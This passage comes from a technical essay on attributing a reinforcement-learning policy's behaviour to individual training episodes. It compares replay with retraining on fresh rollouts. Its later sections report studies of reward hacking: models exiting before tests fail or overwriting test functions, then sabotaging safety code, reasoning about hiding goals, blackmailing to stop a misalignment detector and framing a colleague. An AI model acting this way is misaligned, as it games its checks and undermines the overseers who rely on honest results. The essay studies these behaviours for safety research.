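The weighted average of the last column is about −0.005. As measured by the expected replay effect, learning slightly more from a rewarded choice of the better option would make the final policy slightly less likely to choose that option.

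This happens because the update divides by the current probability of the chosen option. At a probability of 0.50, a rewarded choice of the better option in round 2 raises the log-odds by 2/0.50 = 4. At 0.51, the learner starts 0.04 higher, but the step is only 2/0.51 ≈ 3.92, so it ends about 0.04 lower. If the log instead contains a rewarded choice of the worse option, that option's probability has fallen from 0.50 to 0.49, so the downward step is 0.08 larger and again more than cancels the 0.04 lead. The learner keeps the lead only when round 2 has no reward, and so no second step.

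With fresh data, the higher probability entering round 2 also makes the learner choose the better option more often. That choice leads to a final probability of 0.982, compared with an average of 0.066 after the worse option. The shift in data therefore contributes 0.275 × 0.916 ≈ 0.252. Adding the −0.005 gives a total of about +0.247.

Rege proves more generally that, for any second step size above 1, the signs are opposite whenever the worse option's chance of giving a reward is close enough to 1. The paper's informal explanation, in which a learner chooses the worse option, receives nothing and corrects itself, doesn't match the proof. The proof starts from a rewarded choice of the better option, and under the paper's update rule a reward of zero changes nothing.

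If we remove the first episode completely instead of changing its weight slightly, the effects in this case are +0.002 by expected replay and +0.240 with fresh data, so the signs agree. They become opposite again if the worse option gives a reward with probability 0.95, at −0.004 and +0.237. The negative effect is always small here, because with the same first round, no choice of second step size and reward probability takes the replay derivative below about −0.025. A developer who relied on replay would mainly make the mistake of concluding that the episode hardly mattered. Getting its direction wrong would be a secondary mistake.

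Third, the reversal depends on Rege's choice to divide by the altered learner's own probability in the replay. If Rege divided by the recorded probability instead, the second step would be the same length for both learners, the head start would remain, and the expected replay derivative would be about +0.032.

The shortcut example never divides by a probability, and its signs cannot disagree, however long the run. If both learners train on the same answer, the one that enters a round with a higher x also leaves with a higher x, because their steps never differ enough to reverse their order. With fresh data, the learner with the higher x is also more likely to take the shortcut, which only increases its lead. But Chung and colleagues show that the natural policy gradient, a standard variant of the update, does divide by the action's probability. This variant adjusts each step to how strongly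 the parameters affect the policy's probabilities.

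## When can a replay stand in for retraining with fresh rollouts?

The expected fresh-rollout effect is the expected replay effect plus the data-shift term. A replay can therefore stand in for retraining if the data-shift term is small, or if a developer can calculate it without collecting new episodes.

### Small steps

Rege proves that the term is small in one setting, a learner that repeatedly chooses between two options, like the one in the sign-reversal example. Suppose that neither option's probability ever falls below c, that no step size exceeds c/(1 − c), and that the measured behavior changes by at most b times any change in the policy. For a slight change in the episode's weight, the gap between the two expected effects is then at most

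$$\frac{b\,(T-t)}{16\,c^3}\;\eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T}\eta_u$$

where η_t is the step size in the episode's round and T − t is the number of rounds that remain. With a constant step size η, the bound contains η². The influence itself is proportional to η, so halving the step size halves the bound relative to the influence. The reason is that the data route needs two small steps in a row. The episode moves the policy a little, which slightly changes the later choices, and each of those choices again moves the policy only a little.

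The bound has two weaknesses when applied to a language model. It assumes that probabilities stay away from 0, but the behaviors that worry developers often start out rare. For the coding model's exploit, which has a probability of 0.01, the factor 1/(16c³) is 62,500. The bound also grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds. Suppose the step sizes are so small that the limit used in the proof lets the policy move by at most 0.1 before training ends. With five rounds left, the bound already allows a gap as large as the largest possible replay effect.

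A bound on a replay's error can be far too pessimistic, but the error does grow with the number of rounds. The shortcut example shows this if we measure the behavior by the log-odds x. Suppose one learner is slightly ahead of another in x and both train on the same recorded answer. The lead is multiplied by 1 − ηp(1 − p), because the learner that is ahead takes a smaller step toward the shortcut if the answer used it and a larger step away if it didn't. With fresh data, the learner that is ahead also takes the shortcut more often, which on average restores exactly what it lost. So the expected lead shrinks every round in a replay but does not shrink with fresh data.

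| Step size | Later rounds | Share of the fresh-rollout effect that replay captures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 99.7% |
| 0.02 | 100 | 72% |
| 0.02 | 1,000 | 4% |

These figures are for a policy that starts at p = 0.2 and for a slight change in the first shortcut's weight. Whether a replay can stand in for retraining depends roughly on the step size times the number of rounds, which is the total amount of learning still to come. Developers who reduce the step size usually train for longer, so small steps justify a replay over a few rounds but not over a whole run.

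### What no replay can reveal

Rege proves that more replays do not, in general, recover the missing term. A developer could know how likely every possible future was in the original run, and replay each one with every possible weight on the episode, and still be unable to determine the fresh-rollout effect.

The proof uses a run with two rounds. The first episode is always the same, and it sets the learner's only parameter, θ, to w − 1, where w is the episode's weight. So θ is 0 in the real run (w = 1) and −1 if we remove the episode (w = 0). In round 2 the learner observes a 1 with probability sigmoid(γθ) and a 0 otherwise, where γ is a property of the environment. The final behavior is the number observed in round 2.

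In the real run, θ is 0, so both observations have probability 1/2 for any γ. In a replay, the final behavior equals the recorded observation regardless of the weight, so every replay effect is zero. With fresh data, a small change in the weight changes the probability of observing a 1 by γ/4 times that amount, because the sigmoid's slope at zero is 1/4.

| γ | Probability of a 1 with the episode | Probability of a 1 without it | Replay effect | Fresh-rollout derivative | Fresh-rollout effect (with minus without) |
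|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0 | −1 | −0.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0 | +1 | +0.48 |

Someone with only logs and replays would find a probability of 0.50 and a replay effect of 0 in every row, so they could not tell the three environments apart. More logs would not help, because every log comes from a learner with θ = 0, and γ matters only when θ is not 0.

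The example is contrived, since few learners forget everything except their last observation. It also leaves out that in language-model training, the policy writes the answers, and a developer can compute how likely any version of the policy is to write any answer. In theory, these probabilities are often enough to supply the information that the replay lacks.

### Reweighting recorded futures

Rege identifies a class of training setups in which logged data can replace fresh rollouts. Each interaction consists of a context x, an action a and a reward r, which for a language model are the prompt, the answer and the grade. In these setups, the learner's current parameters may directly affect only the action. The context and the reward may depend on anything already in the log.

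In this class, we can calculate how likely the altered learner was to produce any recorded future. The probabilities of the prompts and grades are the same for both learners and cancel, which leaves a product of ratios over all later answers:

$$\Lambda = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\theta'_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\theta_s}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

Here θ_s is the original learner's state in round s, and θ′_s is the state that a replay without the episode reaches in the same round. The expected behavior without the episode is then the average of Λ times the replayed behavior over the original learner's futures, so the altered learner never has to collect rollouts.

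In the shortcut example, the probability of a second shortcut after the first is 0.553 for the original learner and 0.2 for the altered one. A log with a second shortcut therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.553 ≈ 0.36, and a log with an honest answer gets 0.8/0.447 ≈ 1.79. The replayed learner ends with a shortcut probability of 0.553 on the first log and 0.144 on the second. Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.200 and 0.257, and averaging the results using the original learner's probabilities gives 0.225, exactly the figure for fresh rollouts.

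The method requires *overlap*, which means the original learner must have had some chance of producing every future the altered learner could produce. Language models usually give every token a positive probability, but many samplers discard the least likely tokens before drawing one. Overlap fails if the original learner's sampler discarded a token that the altered learner's would keep.

Rege does not discuss particular language-model pipelines, so the following classification is an inference from the condition.

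| Pipeline | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts and a fixed grader | Yes | The parameters affect only the answers |
| Curriculum that picks prompts by logged success rates | Yes | The same log leads to the same choice of prompts |
| Curriculum that picks prompts by unlogged tests of the current model | No | The parameters affect the prompts directly |
| Reward model retrained only on logged answers and labels | Yes | The same log leads to the same distribution of grades |
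| Reward model that starts from, or shares, the policy's parameters | No | The same answer can get a different grade from an altered policy |
| Self-play against the current policy | Not as it stands | The opponent's moves also depend on the parameters |

Some of the pipelines that fail can be repaired. In self-play, a developer who logs the opponent's moves and their probabilities can treat the moves as further actions and include their probabilities in the product. The impossibility proof concerns only dependence of an unknown form, so a penalty in the reward is also harmless if its formula is known. For example, Shu and colleagues subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model. A replay can keep the grader's raw score and recompute the penalty for the altered policy.

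The toxicity experiment by Liu and colleagues fits the condition well. They trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, a small language model, to write less toxic text. The prompts came from a fixed dataset, a fixed classifier graded the text, and the sampler discarded no tokens.

### One log and collapsing weights

The theorem assumes that we know the distribution of the original learner's futures, but a developer usually has a log of only one. That log gives one value of Λ times the replayed behavior. In the shortcut example the value is either 0.200 or 0.257, which both happen to be close to 0.225, but in longer runs the possible values can differ widely. Analysts often stabilize such estimates by dividing by the sum of the weights, but with one log the weight cancels and leaves the plain replay effect.

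A developer could get more logs by running the original learner several more times from the checkpoint. There would be little point in doing this to test one episode, because it would take about as much generation as running the altered learner. But the developer could reuse the same logs for every episode in that round, with a separate replay for each, so the approach could be worthwhile for testing hundreds of episodes.

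Even with many logs, the weights can make most of them useless. Λ is a product over all later answers, so small differences in probability accumulate until a few logs have enormous weights and the rest almost none. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted logs that would give the same precision. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, then n later episodes leave a fraction of about exp(−ns²) of the sample:

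| Standard deviation of the log-ratio per episode | 1,000 later episodes | 25,600 later episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 99.6% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 8% | Practically none |

The right-hand column is half of the earlier run with 100 rounds of 512 episodes. A standard deviation of 0.05 is small for a long answer. If an answer has 1,000 tokens whose log-ratios vary independently, a standard deviation of 0.0016 per token is enough to produce it.

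For a slight change in the episode's weight, the product becomes a sum, which avoids the collapse but is still noisy. Rege writes the data-shift term as the average of the change in behavior after the episode's update times a *score*, which measures how much more likely the change in weight makes the recorded future. Suppose each of 1,000 later episodes contributes to the score with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the final behavior has a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the earlier estimate of how many runs an average needs. If the score and the behavior are nearly independent, detecting a data-shift term of 0.001 takes about 7,800 logs, so this method has no advantage over rerunning.

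The ratios have a more modest use that works with a single replay, although it does not come from Rege. The data-shift term cannot be larger than the range of possible final behaviors times the share of probability that moves from some futures to others. A standard inequality due to Pinsker then gives

$$|\text{data-shift term}| \le (B_{\max}-B_{\min})\sqrt{K/2}$$

where K is the KL divergence between the original learner's futures and the altered learner's. In the class that Rege identifies, K is the sum of the divergences between the two policies on each later prompt, averaged over logs, so a replay of one log gives an estimate of it. If the estimate is tiny, the developer has a reason to trust the replay. If it is large, the gap may still be small.

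The requirement is strict. In the earlier example where the coding model ends at an exploit rate of either 0.02 or 0.60, keeping the term below 0.01 requires K to be below about 0.0006 for the rest of the run, an average divergence of about 0.00000002 per episode over 25,600 episodes.

### Letting the data respond for a few rounds

When a full rerun is impractical and a replay leaves out too much, a developer can let the data respond for L rounds and then return data collection to the original learner. Rege also bounds the effect that each omitted round contributes by the product of three quantities: how much of the episode's effect on the parameters remains at that round, how strongly the data depend on the parameters, and how much the final behavior varies with the data that could be collected. A developer could in principle estimate these quantities and choose the smallest L for which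 the bounds on the omitted rounds total less than a chosen tolerance.

Suppose the first later round can contribute at most 0.01 to the error, and each round after that at most 0.9 times as much as the one before. The contributions after round L then add up to at most 0.1 × 0.9^L, so 44 rounds of fresh data keep the error below 0.001. If the push does not fade, each round without fresh data can add another 0.01, so the whole run needs fresh data. In the shortcut example with a step size of 0.02, the push fades by only 0.3 percent per round in a replay, so it takes more than 1,400 rounds to fall to 1 percent of its original size. Early discoveries that later training keeps reinforcing therefore need the most rounds of fresh data, and they are also the episodes a developer most wants to trace.

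Most published methods for online learning are at the short end of this scale. Hu and colleagues' local method stays within one round, so it involves no later data, and the replay effect and the fresh-rollout effect are the same. They chose this limit because gradients cannot pass through random sampling.

The I-PPO method of Shu and colleagues scores each episode by taking the product of its gradient and the gradient of the loss on a set of good human solutions. It leaves episodes with negative scores out of the update and weights the others in proportion to their scores. This score, too, is an estimate for one round. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works within a single minibatch, dropping any sample whose gradient points against the minibatch average. It assumes that most samples are beneficial. In the coding model, such a filter could end up keeping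 exploits once they made up most of the minibatch.

These filters can improve training. In Shu and colleagues' main comparison, across five models and three datasets, I-PPO always produced more exactly correct answers than ordinary PPO. But a filter only has to be better than chance at picking out samples that are bad for the next update, and it can do this without measuring an episode's effect on the final model.

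There is evidence that a sample's local score can differ from its long-run effect. In a simulated lunar lander, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful over a short horizon but helped in the long run, including one that stabilized the lander. Local scores also tended to be too high for samples from late in an episode. Hu and colleagues tracked which records most influenced a simulated driver as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the top records were those that rewarded slowing down or penalized other actions, regardless of the traffic. Later they came mostly from situations that resembled tailing a car, and near the end most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. A local score from the last round would therefore miss most of how the behavior formed.

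Nautiyal shows this failure in a language model. The extra rewards that reinforced the "frobnitz" habit came only in the first 200 of 1,000 training steps. A baseline modeled on local attribution searched only a window of late answers, so it selected none of the answers that had earned the extra reward. This result does not measure how well local scores work inside the right round, but in a real case the developer does not know which round that is.

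### Carrying the data route through the estimate

Liu and colleagues try to include later data without collecting any. Their estimator RL-IF follows the parameter difference Δ from round to round, using the two-term recursion described earlier. Over a whole round t, this amounts to multiplying the difference by a matrix:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = C_t\,\Delta_t, \qquad C_t = A_t + S_t$$

A_t describes how the round's updates transform the difference when the data stay fixed. S_t, the sampling term, accounts for the change in how likely the policy was to produce the data. Dropping S_t gives an estimator of the replay effect that needs less compute.

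They also prove a bound on how much the sampling terms can add over H rounds:

$$\Big\|\prod_t C_t - \prod_t A_t\Big\| \le \big(e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha} - 1\big)\prod_t \|A_t\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L_{\max}}\;\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda_H)^2}$$

G bounds the size of the gradients, Λ_H bounds the curvature of the loss, and L_max bounds how sharply a sample's probability changes with the parameters. Relative to the product of the norms on the right-hand side, the sampling terms can add at most 18 percent over two rounds and 75 percent over 100 rounds if α is 0.1. If α is 1, these limits rise to 444 percent and about 27,000 percent, so the bound is informative only when α is small.

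The bound assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds since the removed sample, so no single schedule can satisfy it for samples from different rounds. The product η₀Λ_H must also be below 1. On Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues measured a curvature of about 2,400 and used a learning rate of 0.0001, with 20 passes over the data per round. Even with one update per pass, η₀Λ_H would be 4.8. This comparison is rough because the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while the Ant runs used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step. The right-hand side of the bound also uses the largest amplification that the updates could produce in any direction. If an episode pushes the policy in a direction that the updates shrink, as in the shortcut example, the sampling terms can matter far more than the bound suggests.

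So the theory does not explain why sampling effects would be small on Ant. That is a question for the experiments.

### How well do the estimates predict actual retraining?

The *linear datamodeling score* tests an attribution method on groups of samples instead of single ones. For each of many random subsets of the training data, the sum of the method's scores serves as a prediction of how much the behavior will change after retraining without that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the changes measured by actually retraining. It is 1 if the method ranks the subsets correctly and around 0 if its predictions are worthless. The test assumes that individual effects roughly add up.

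Liu and colleagues computed it for Ant and for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the 100 subsets and 32 reruns per subset described earlier. Training lasted two rounds, and the retrained policies collected their own later data. On FrozenLake, a small navigation task, they removed single samples and reported the ordinary correlation between predicted and measured effects. The table gives means and standard errors.

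| Estimator | Ant | HalfCheetah | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 | |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
| RL-IF, updates only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
| RL-IF, updates and sampling | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the sampling term makes no visible difference. On FrozenLake it appears to help, and without it RL-IF does no better than TracIn, which ignores later updates. But RL-IF's FrozenLake figures with and without the term differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, if we treat them as independent.

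Liu and colleagues explain the contrast with a diagnostic ratio, the learning rate times the sampling sensitivity divided by the curvature. The ratio is 0.0092 for FrozenLake, 0.000018 for HalfCheetah and 0.0000005 for Ant. The order of these values fits the results, but FrozenLake used plain gradient descent and the other two used Adam, so their learning rates are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues do not report the ratio for their language model.

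The first two columns don't establish that replay is good enough in practice, partly because they cover only two rounds. Removing a sample from the first round can change only one later batch of data, and removing one from the second round can change none. The data route has hardly had time to act, whereas in the coding model it acts through hundreds of exploits over many rounds.

The scores are also low in absolute terms. A rank correlation of about 0.2 means that the predictions account for roughly 4 or 5 percent of the variation in the ranks. This may be partly due to noise in the measured effects, which is still considerable with 32 reruns. Whatever the cause, both estimators miss most of the variation, so the test is a weak way to compare them.

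The comparison is also between two estimators, not between two kinds of retraining. Adding the sampling term would also fail to raise the score if the effect were large but the term estimated it poorly. The estimate may be poor because Liu and colleagues compute the term using only the probability of the action in a given situation, and leave out how the policy's earlier actions change which situations it reaches. For a walking robot, that omitted effect could be a large part of the data route. It would matter less for a language model that answers fixed prompts in one attempt, provided that the sample is the whole answer.

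Their toxicity experiment does not settle the matter for language models. It used the version without the sampling term, over windows of two rounds. Filtering sped up training by a factor of more than three, but the experiment did not compare the scores with the effects of retraining. Liu and colleagues say that the sampling term need not be small in general, and they leave open when it becomes dominant.

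A newer experiment by Nautiyal, from October 2026, does retrain a language model. In a setup close to the main one, removing all the answers that had received the extra reward lowered the rate of the planted reply by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs, while removing the same number of random answers changed nothing. The answers with the extra reward therefore mattered as a group. But Nautiyal does not state whether the retrained models wrote their own later answers or trained on recorded ones, so we cannot use the result to judge how much the two methods would differ. The extra reward also continued throughout training, so the removed group included late answers as well as early ones.

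The same work gives a reason to be careful with gradient-based estimates of either effect. The best-known estimators found the rewarded answers with a precision of about 0.4, more than four times chance. A control that ignored behavior and ranked training steps by gradient size did as well or better in two of three runs. In GRPO, a step has a large gradient when many of its groups contain unequal rewards, and the planted reward made them unequal.

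None of these experiments compares a replay with fresh rollouts over a full language-model run. A direct test would remove the same episodes in two runs from the same checkpoint, one using the recorded data and the other using fresh rollouts, and repeat this for horizons of 1, 5, 20 and 100 rounds. Liu and colleagues ran both fixed-rollout and fresh-rollout experiments, but did not make the same removals in both.

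## Which definition answers which question about where a disposition came from?

The right definition depends on what a developer wants to know about an unwanted disposition. Five questions come up often, and one well-known case shows which of them researchers have begun to answer.

### A case of misalignment from reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, as the coding model does. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that reward hacking can have much wider effects. They told a pretrained model about several hacks, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents added to its training text. They then trained it on coding tasks they knew could be hacked, taken from Anthropic's own training runs. One hack made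 the program exit before any test could fail.

The model learned to hack and also began to misbehave in settings unrelated to those tasks, a pattern researchers call *emergent misalignment*. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its responses.

MacDiarmid and colleagues compared this with runs in which they changed the prompts, the rewards or the data. In *inoculation prompting*, a line in the training prompt describes hacking as acceptable. With that line, the model still hacked in more than 99 percent of episodes, but its misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent. Preventing the model from hacking also reduced misalignment, as did more varied safety training.

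Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would normally fail. Models that learned to hack became more misaligned, but models that hacked under an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never hacked. Jose and Stastny also tried first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior, but those models ended up more misaligned than models that hacked without having seen the documents.

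These comparisons all change a condition for a whole run, and none removes a particular episode, so they answer only some of the five questions.

| Question | Definition that fits | Evidence from reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Would this model have the disposition if it had not learned from this episode? | Fresh-rollout effect, averaged over later draws | No direct test |
| Would retraining on the cleaned log remove it? | Replay effect | No direct test |
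| Would screening out such episodes prevent it in the next run? | Whole-run average for the screening rule | Runs with changed prompts or rewards, and one screening experiment |
| Did early behavior strengthen itself through the data it produced? | Expected fresh-rollout effect minus expected replay effect | Indirect |
| Who answers for a tampered or misgraded episode? | None is enough | Not a purely causal question |

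As of December 2026, no published study seems to have computed more than one of these definitions for a learned disposition. Liu and colleagues retrained with both recorded and fresh rollouts, but measured a proxy for the return in control tasks. Nautiyal comes closest to tracing a disposition to its episodes, but used a planted nonsense reply and only one kind of retraining.

### How can we measure a disposition?

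Attribution methods for reinforcement learning usually target something simpler than a disposition. Hu and colleagues use either the log-probability of one action in one situation or a proxy for the return. The return is a poor measure of a hacking disposition because successful hacks raise it, and a single action may come from a situation that the model rarely meets. Irfan and colleagues explained what their original driving agent would have done differently just before each of 140 failures by altered versions of it. The original agent passed through that situation on its own drive in only 38 of these cases.

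A disposition needs a battery of tests in varied situations. Jose and Stastny give each model the score

$$S = \frac{1}{10}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{8} P_i + M + F\right)$$

The eight scores P_i measure behaviors such as unprompted deception and cooperation with misuse in conversations where an automated auditor probes the model in 101 scenarios. M is the share of 100 samples in which the model responds in a misaligned way to news of a system that would detect misalignment, for example by using blackmail to stop it. F is the share of 100 samples in which the model frames a colleague for a legal violation to expand its own role.

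We also need a threshold score above which we say a model has the disposition. One option is the highest score among control runs that never hacked. But with n control runs, another run of the same kind has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding that score by luck. That chance is one in six with five control runs, and reducing it to one in twenty requires 19 control runs.

Researchers should also check whether another threshold would change the conclusion. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) uses thresholds from 50 to 90 for counting a response as misaligned. The misalignment rates change, but the pattern before and after fine-tuning stays the same across three tasks and four models.

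A single test can also dominate an average. The synthetic documents raised misalignment even before reinforcement learning, mainly on the test about the monitoring system. Jose and Stastny therefore repeated their comparisons without that test, and the main results held.

Two easier measures, the rate of hacking and the model's own answers about hacking, would have been misleading in this case. Inoculated models hack almost all the time, so their rate of hacking doesn't measure the wider misalignment. The models trained on synthetic documents described hacking favorably and defended that view in debate, which suggested that the documents had worked, yet these models became the most misaligned.

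The tests should also be independent of the training reward. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write less toxic text, they tested it on prompts from a different dataset and scored its answers with a different classifier. A model that had only learned to exploit the first classifier's errors would have been less likely to pass.

### How much does a disposition vary between runs?

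Researchers rarely repeat a training run many times, but the available results differ widely between seeds. In Nautiyal's main setup, three runs with identical settings gave the planted reply on 100, 40 and 70 percent of test prompts. Each test had 20 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points at a rate of 40 percent, so the small number of prompts is unlikely to explain all of the spread.

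*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives with three seeds each, using a "dependence gap" that it checks against perturbation controls. Under one objective, the gap was positive for two seeds and negative for the third. The gap in every run was statistically significant against that run's own controls, so a researcher with only the third run could have confidently reported the opposite result.

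| Work | Measure | Runs | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nautiyal | Rate of the planted reply | 3 | 1.00, 0.40, 0.70 |
| *Why2Speak*, accuracy objective | Dependence gap | 3 | +0.046, −0.070, +0.110 |
| *Why2Speak*, faithfulness objective | Dependence gap | 3 | +0.080, +0.110, +0.063 |
| Jose and Stastny, hackers without documents | Ten-part misalignment score | 5 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Jose and Stastny, hackers with documents | Ten-part misalignment score | 4 | 0.37 to 0.55 |

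Emergent misalignment from supervised fine-tuning on a narrow task also varies. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, and only two showed emergent misalignment consistently across seeds.

Each run therefore counts as one piece of evidence. A million responses from one model measure that model precisely, but they are little evidence of what another seed would produce. Jose and Stastny point out that error bars based on pooled responses can understate the variation between runs, so they also reduced each run to one score and used a permutation test. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, which the comparison in the last two rows reached.

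### Would this model have the disposition if it had not learned from this episode?

This question is about one model and one past episode, so the history up to the episode should stay fixed and the later data should be free to change. The fresh-rollout effect does this. For a disposition with a threshold b, the useful quantity is the chance that the final model has it:

$$P_w(h) = \sum_c Q_w(c\mid h)\,\mathbf{1}\big[B_w(h,c)\ge b\big]$$

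The last factor is 1 if the final score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. As before, h is the history, c is a possible sequence of later episodes, and w is the episode's weight. A developer should report both P₁, the chance with the episode, and P₀, the chance without it. If P₁ is 50 percent and P₀ is 40 percent, as in the earlier example with two clusters, the model might well have acquired the disposition without the episode.

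Estimating these chances requires many reruns. If the disposition appears in 8 of 20 reruns without the episode, the 95 percent confidence interval for P₀ runs from 19 to 64 percent. Even if it never appears in 20 reruns, P₀ could be as high as 14 percent.

The developer also needs to check that each rerun starts from the intended checkpoint. Nautiyal found that one run had silently resumed an interrupted attempt and mixed the files of two runs, but had still passed a simple test of whether training had worked.

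A replay would mislead here because it keeps later exploits that the policy might never have produced without the episode. An average over whole runs would also mislead, since it describes whichever episode falls at that position in training.

A threshold can hide a large effect, so a developer should also report the average score. When Nautiyal removed the answers with the extra reward, the model in the run with the largest drop still gave the planted reply about 65 percent of the time, because a short round of supervised training had taught it the habit beforehand. The model therefore still had the disposition by his main criterion, a rate above 10 percent.

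In the reward-hacking case, one early hack probably made little difference to whether the disposition appeared. The researchers had told the model about the hacks, so it would probably have tried another soon. Jose and Stastny's models trained on documents were hacking in nearly every run after 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps. The base model learned hacking less reliably, so an early success could have mattered more there. This is an inference from how the runs developed, since nobody removed an early hack and continued training.

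Even if we know P₁ and P₀ accurately, we cannot tell from them whether this particular run would have developed the disposition without the episode.

### Would retraining on the cleaned log remove it?

Here the developer plans to retrain on the recorded episodes after removing the ones that seem to have caused the problem. Replay is the right definition because the new learner will not collect its own data. The fresh-rollout effect would measure what happens in a different training run. Since a cleaned log usually omits many episodes, the developer should measure the effect of removing them together.

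The choice between zero weight and deletion matters here too. In a setup like Jose and Stastny's, where hacks pass the tests and honest answers fail, a replay that gives the hacks zero weight would still train the model away from honest answers, but a replay that deletes the hacks would not.

Deleting the hacking episodes might remove the disposition only because it removes almost all the training. By the end of their runs, the models hacked nearly 100 percent of the time, so deleting those episodes from the later batches would leave hardly any. A useful replay needs enough successful honest answers to teach the skill the developer wants.

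Cleaning a log can also remove useful lessons. On the full driving task, the original agent of Irfan and colleagues reached its goal from 33 of 40 test starts. Replaying the training without the updates from bad experiences in its last part produced an agent that reached the goal from none. Similarly, a hack that the grader caught may have helped teach a language model not to hack. The developer should therefore treat rewarded and penalized hacks separately.

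Replay also requires a complete record. Nautiyal's logs contained hashes of the answers instead of their text, so he had to generate new answers from a saved model for part of his analysis. A developer who wants to retrain on a cleaned log needs the text of the answers and the checks described earlier, which confirm that replaying the full log reproduces the original model.

Even a successful replay does not show that the disposition won't return, because the model may learn the hack again if online training continues with the same flawed grader.

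### Would screening out such episodes prevent it in the next run?

The next run will have different episodes, so no measurement of one past episode answers this. The developer needs to write a screening rule, apply it in many runs from the start, and compare them with runs without it:

$$\text{effect of the rule} = P(\text{disposition}\mid\text{no screening}) - P(\text{disposition}\mid\text{screening})$$

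The average is over whole training runs because replaying the old log with the same episodes removed would not show how a policy behaves when the rule has shaped its training from the beginning. Such a policy might find another hack that the rule misses.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) made such a comparison in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on coding problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. They used ten seeds for each intervention and generally counted a run as hacking if its hacks outnumbered its correct answers. When they screened out every true hack, 4 of the 10 runs still counted as hacking.

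This can happen even though no hack contributed directly to an update. One possible explanation is that zero weighting leaves the effect on siblings in place, so training still makes failed honest answers less likely, and some of their probability may go to hacks. Another is that the model learned part of the hack from answers that did not count as hacks.

With only ten seeds, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate of hacking after screening is wide, from 12 to 74 percent. The result still shows that perfect detection of hacks does not guarantee prevention. A good experiment would also include runs that drop the same number of randomly chosen episodes, because screening reduces the amount of training as well as removing hacks.

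The main comparisons in the Anthropic study are of the same general kind, but they change prompts or rewards instead of screening episodes. They show that a developer can reduce misalignment in a particular training setup without identifying the episodes that caused it. It is unclear how well these results generalize. Jose and Stastny found that inoculation prompts worked, but they cite an earlier open replication that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested.

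Preventing hacking and preventing misalignment are also different goals. A screening rule that halves the rate of hacking might leave the misalignment score unchanged if the remaining hacks are enough to teach the model misalignment. The developer should therefore run the full battery on every final model.

### Did early behavior strengthen itself through the data it produced?

The data-shift term is the expected fresh-rollout effect minus the expected replay effect. It measures how much the episode affected the behavior by changing the data the policy later collected. A positive value means that the episode led the policy to collect data that strengthened the behavior further.

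A graded score works better than a threshold for this comparison. A slight change in an episode's weight hardly ever moves a replayed model across a threshold, so the replay effect would be zero. The formula would then assign the whole effect to the data route, even if the updates also mattered. Removing the episode completely reduces this problem, but changes too small to cross the threshold would still not count.

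Reward hacking can feed on itself in this way, but in GRPO the loop also shuts itself off. If the policy hacks with probability p, and hacks are the only answers that earn a reward, the chance that a group of 16 has unequal rewards is

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

This is 15 percent when the policy hacks 1 percent of the time and 81 percent when it hacks 10 percent of the time, but it falls to 15 percent at a hacking rate of 99 percent and 1.6 percent at 99.9 percent. Jose and Stastny describe the same pattern. Once their models almost always hacked, the updates nearly stopped, and misalignment in the models trained on documents stayed level until the end of training.

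An early hack can therefore influence the data most while hacking is spreading. A rapid rise in hacking is only indirect evidence for the data route, because a model trained on a fixed file full of successful hacks could show a similar rise even though its behavior never changes the file. Only the two kinds of retraining can distinguish these explanations.

The answer also depends on which behavior we mean. The coding tasks gave the model many chances to hack but no chance to frame a colleague. Hacking could therefore strengthen itself through the data the model generated, while the wider misalignment seems to have been a side effect of learning to hack. An inoculation prompt breaks the link between hacking and the wider misalignment, but we can't use it to measure how much of the hacking came through each route. Jose and Stastny note that such prompts can make a model learn to hack faster,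 so they may change the data as well as what the model learns from it.

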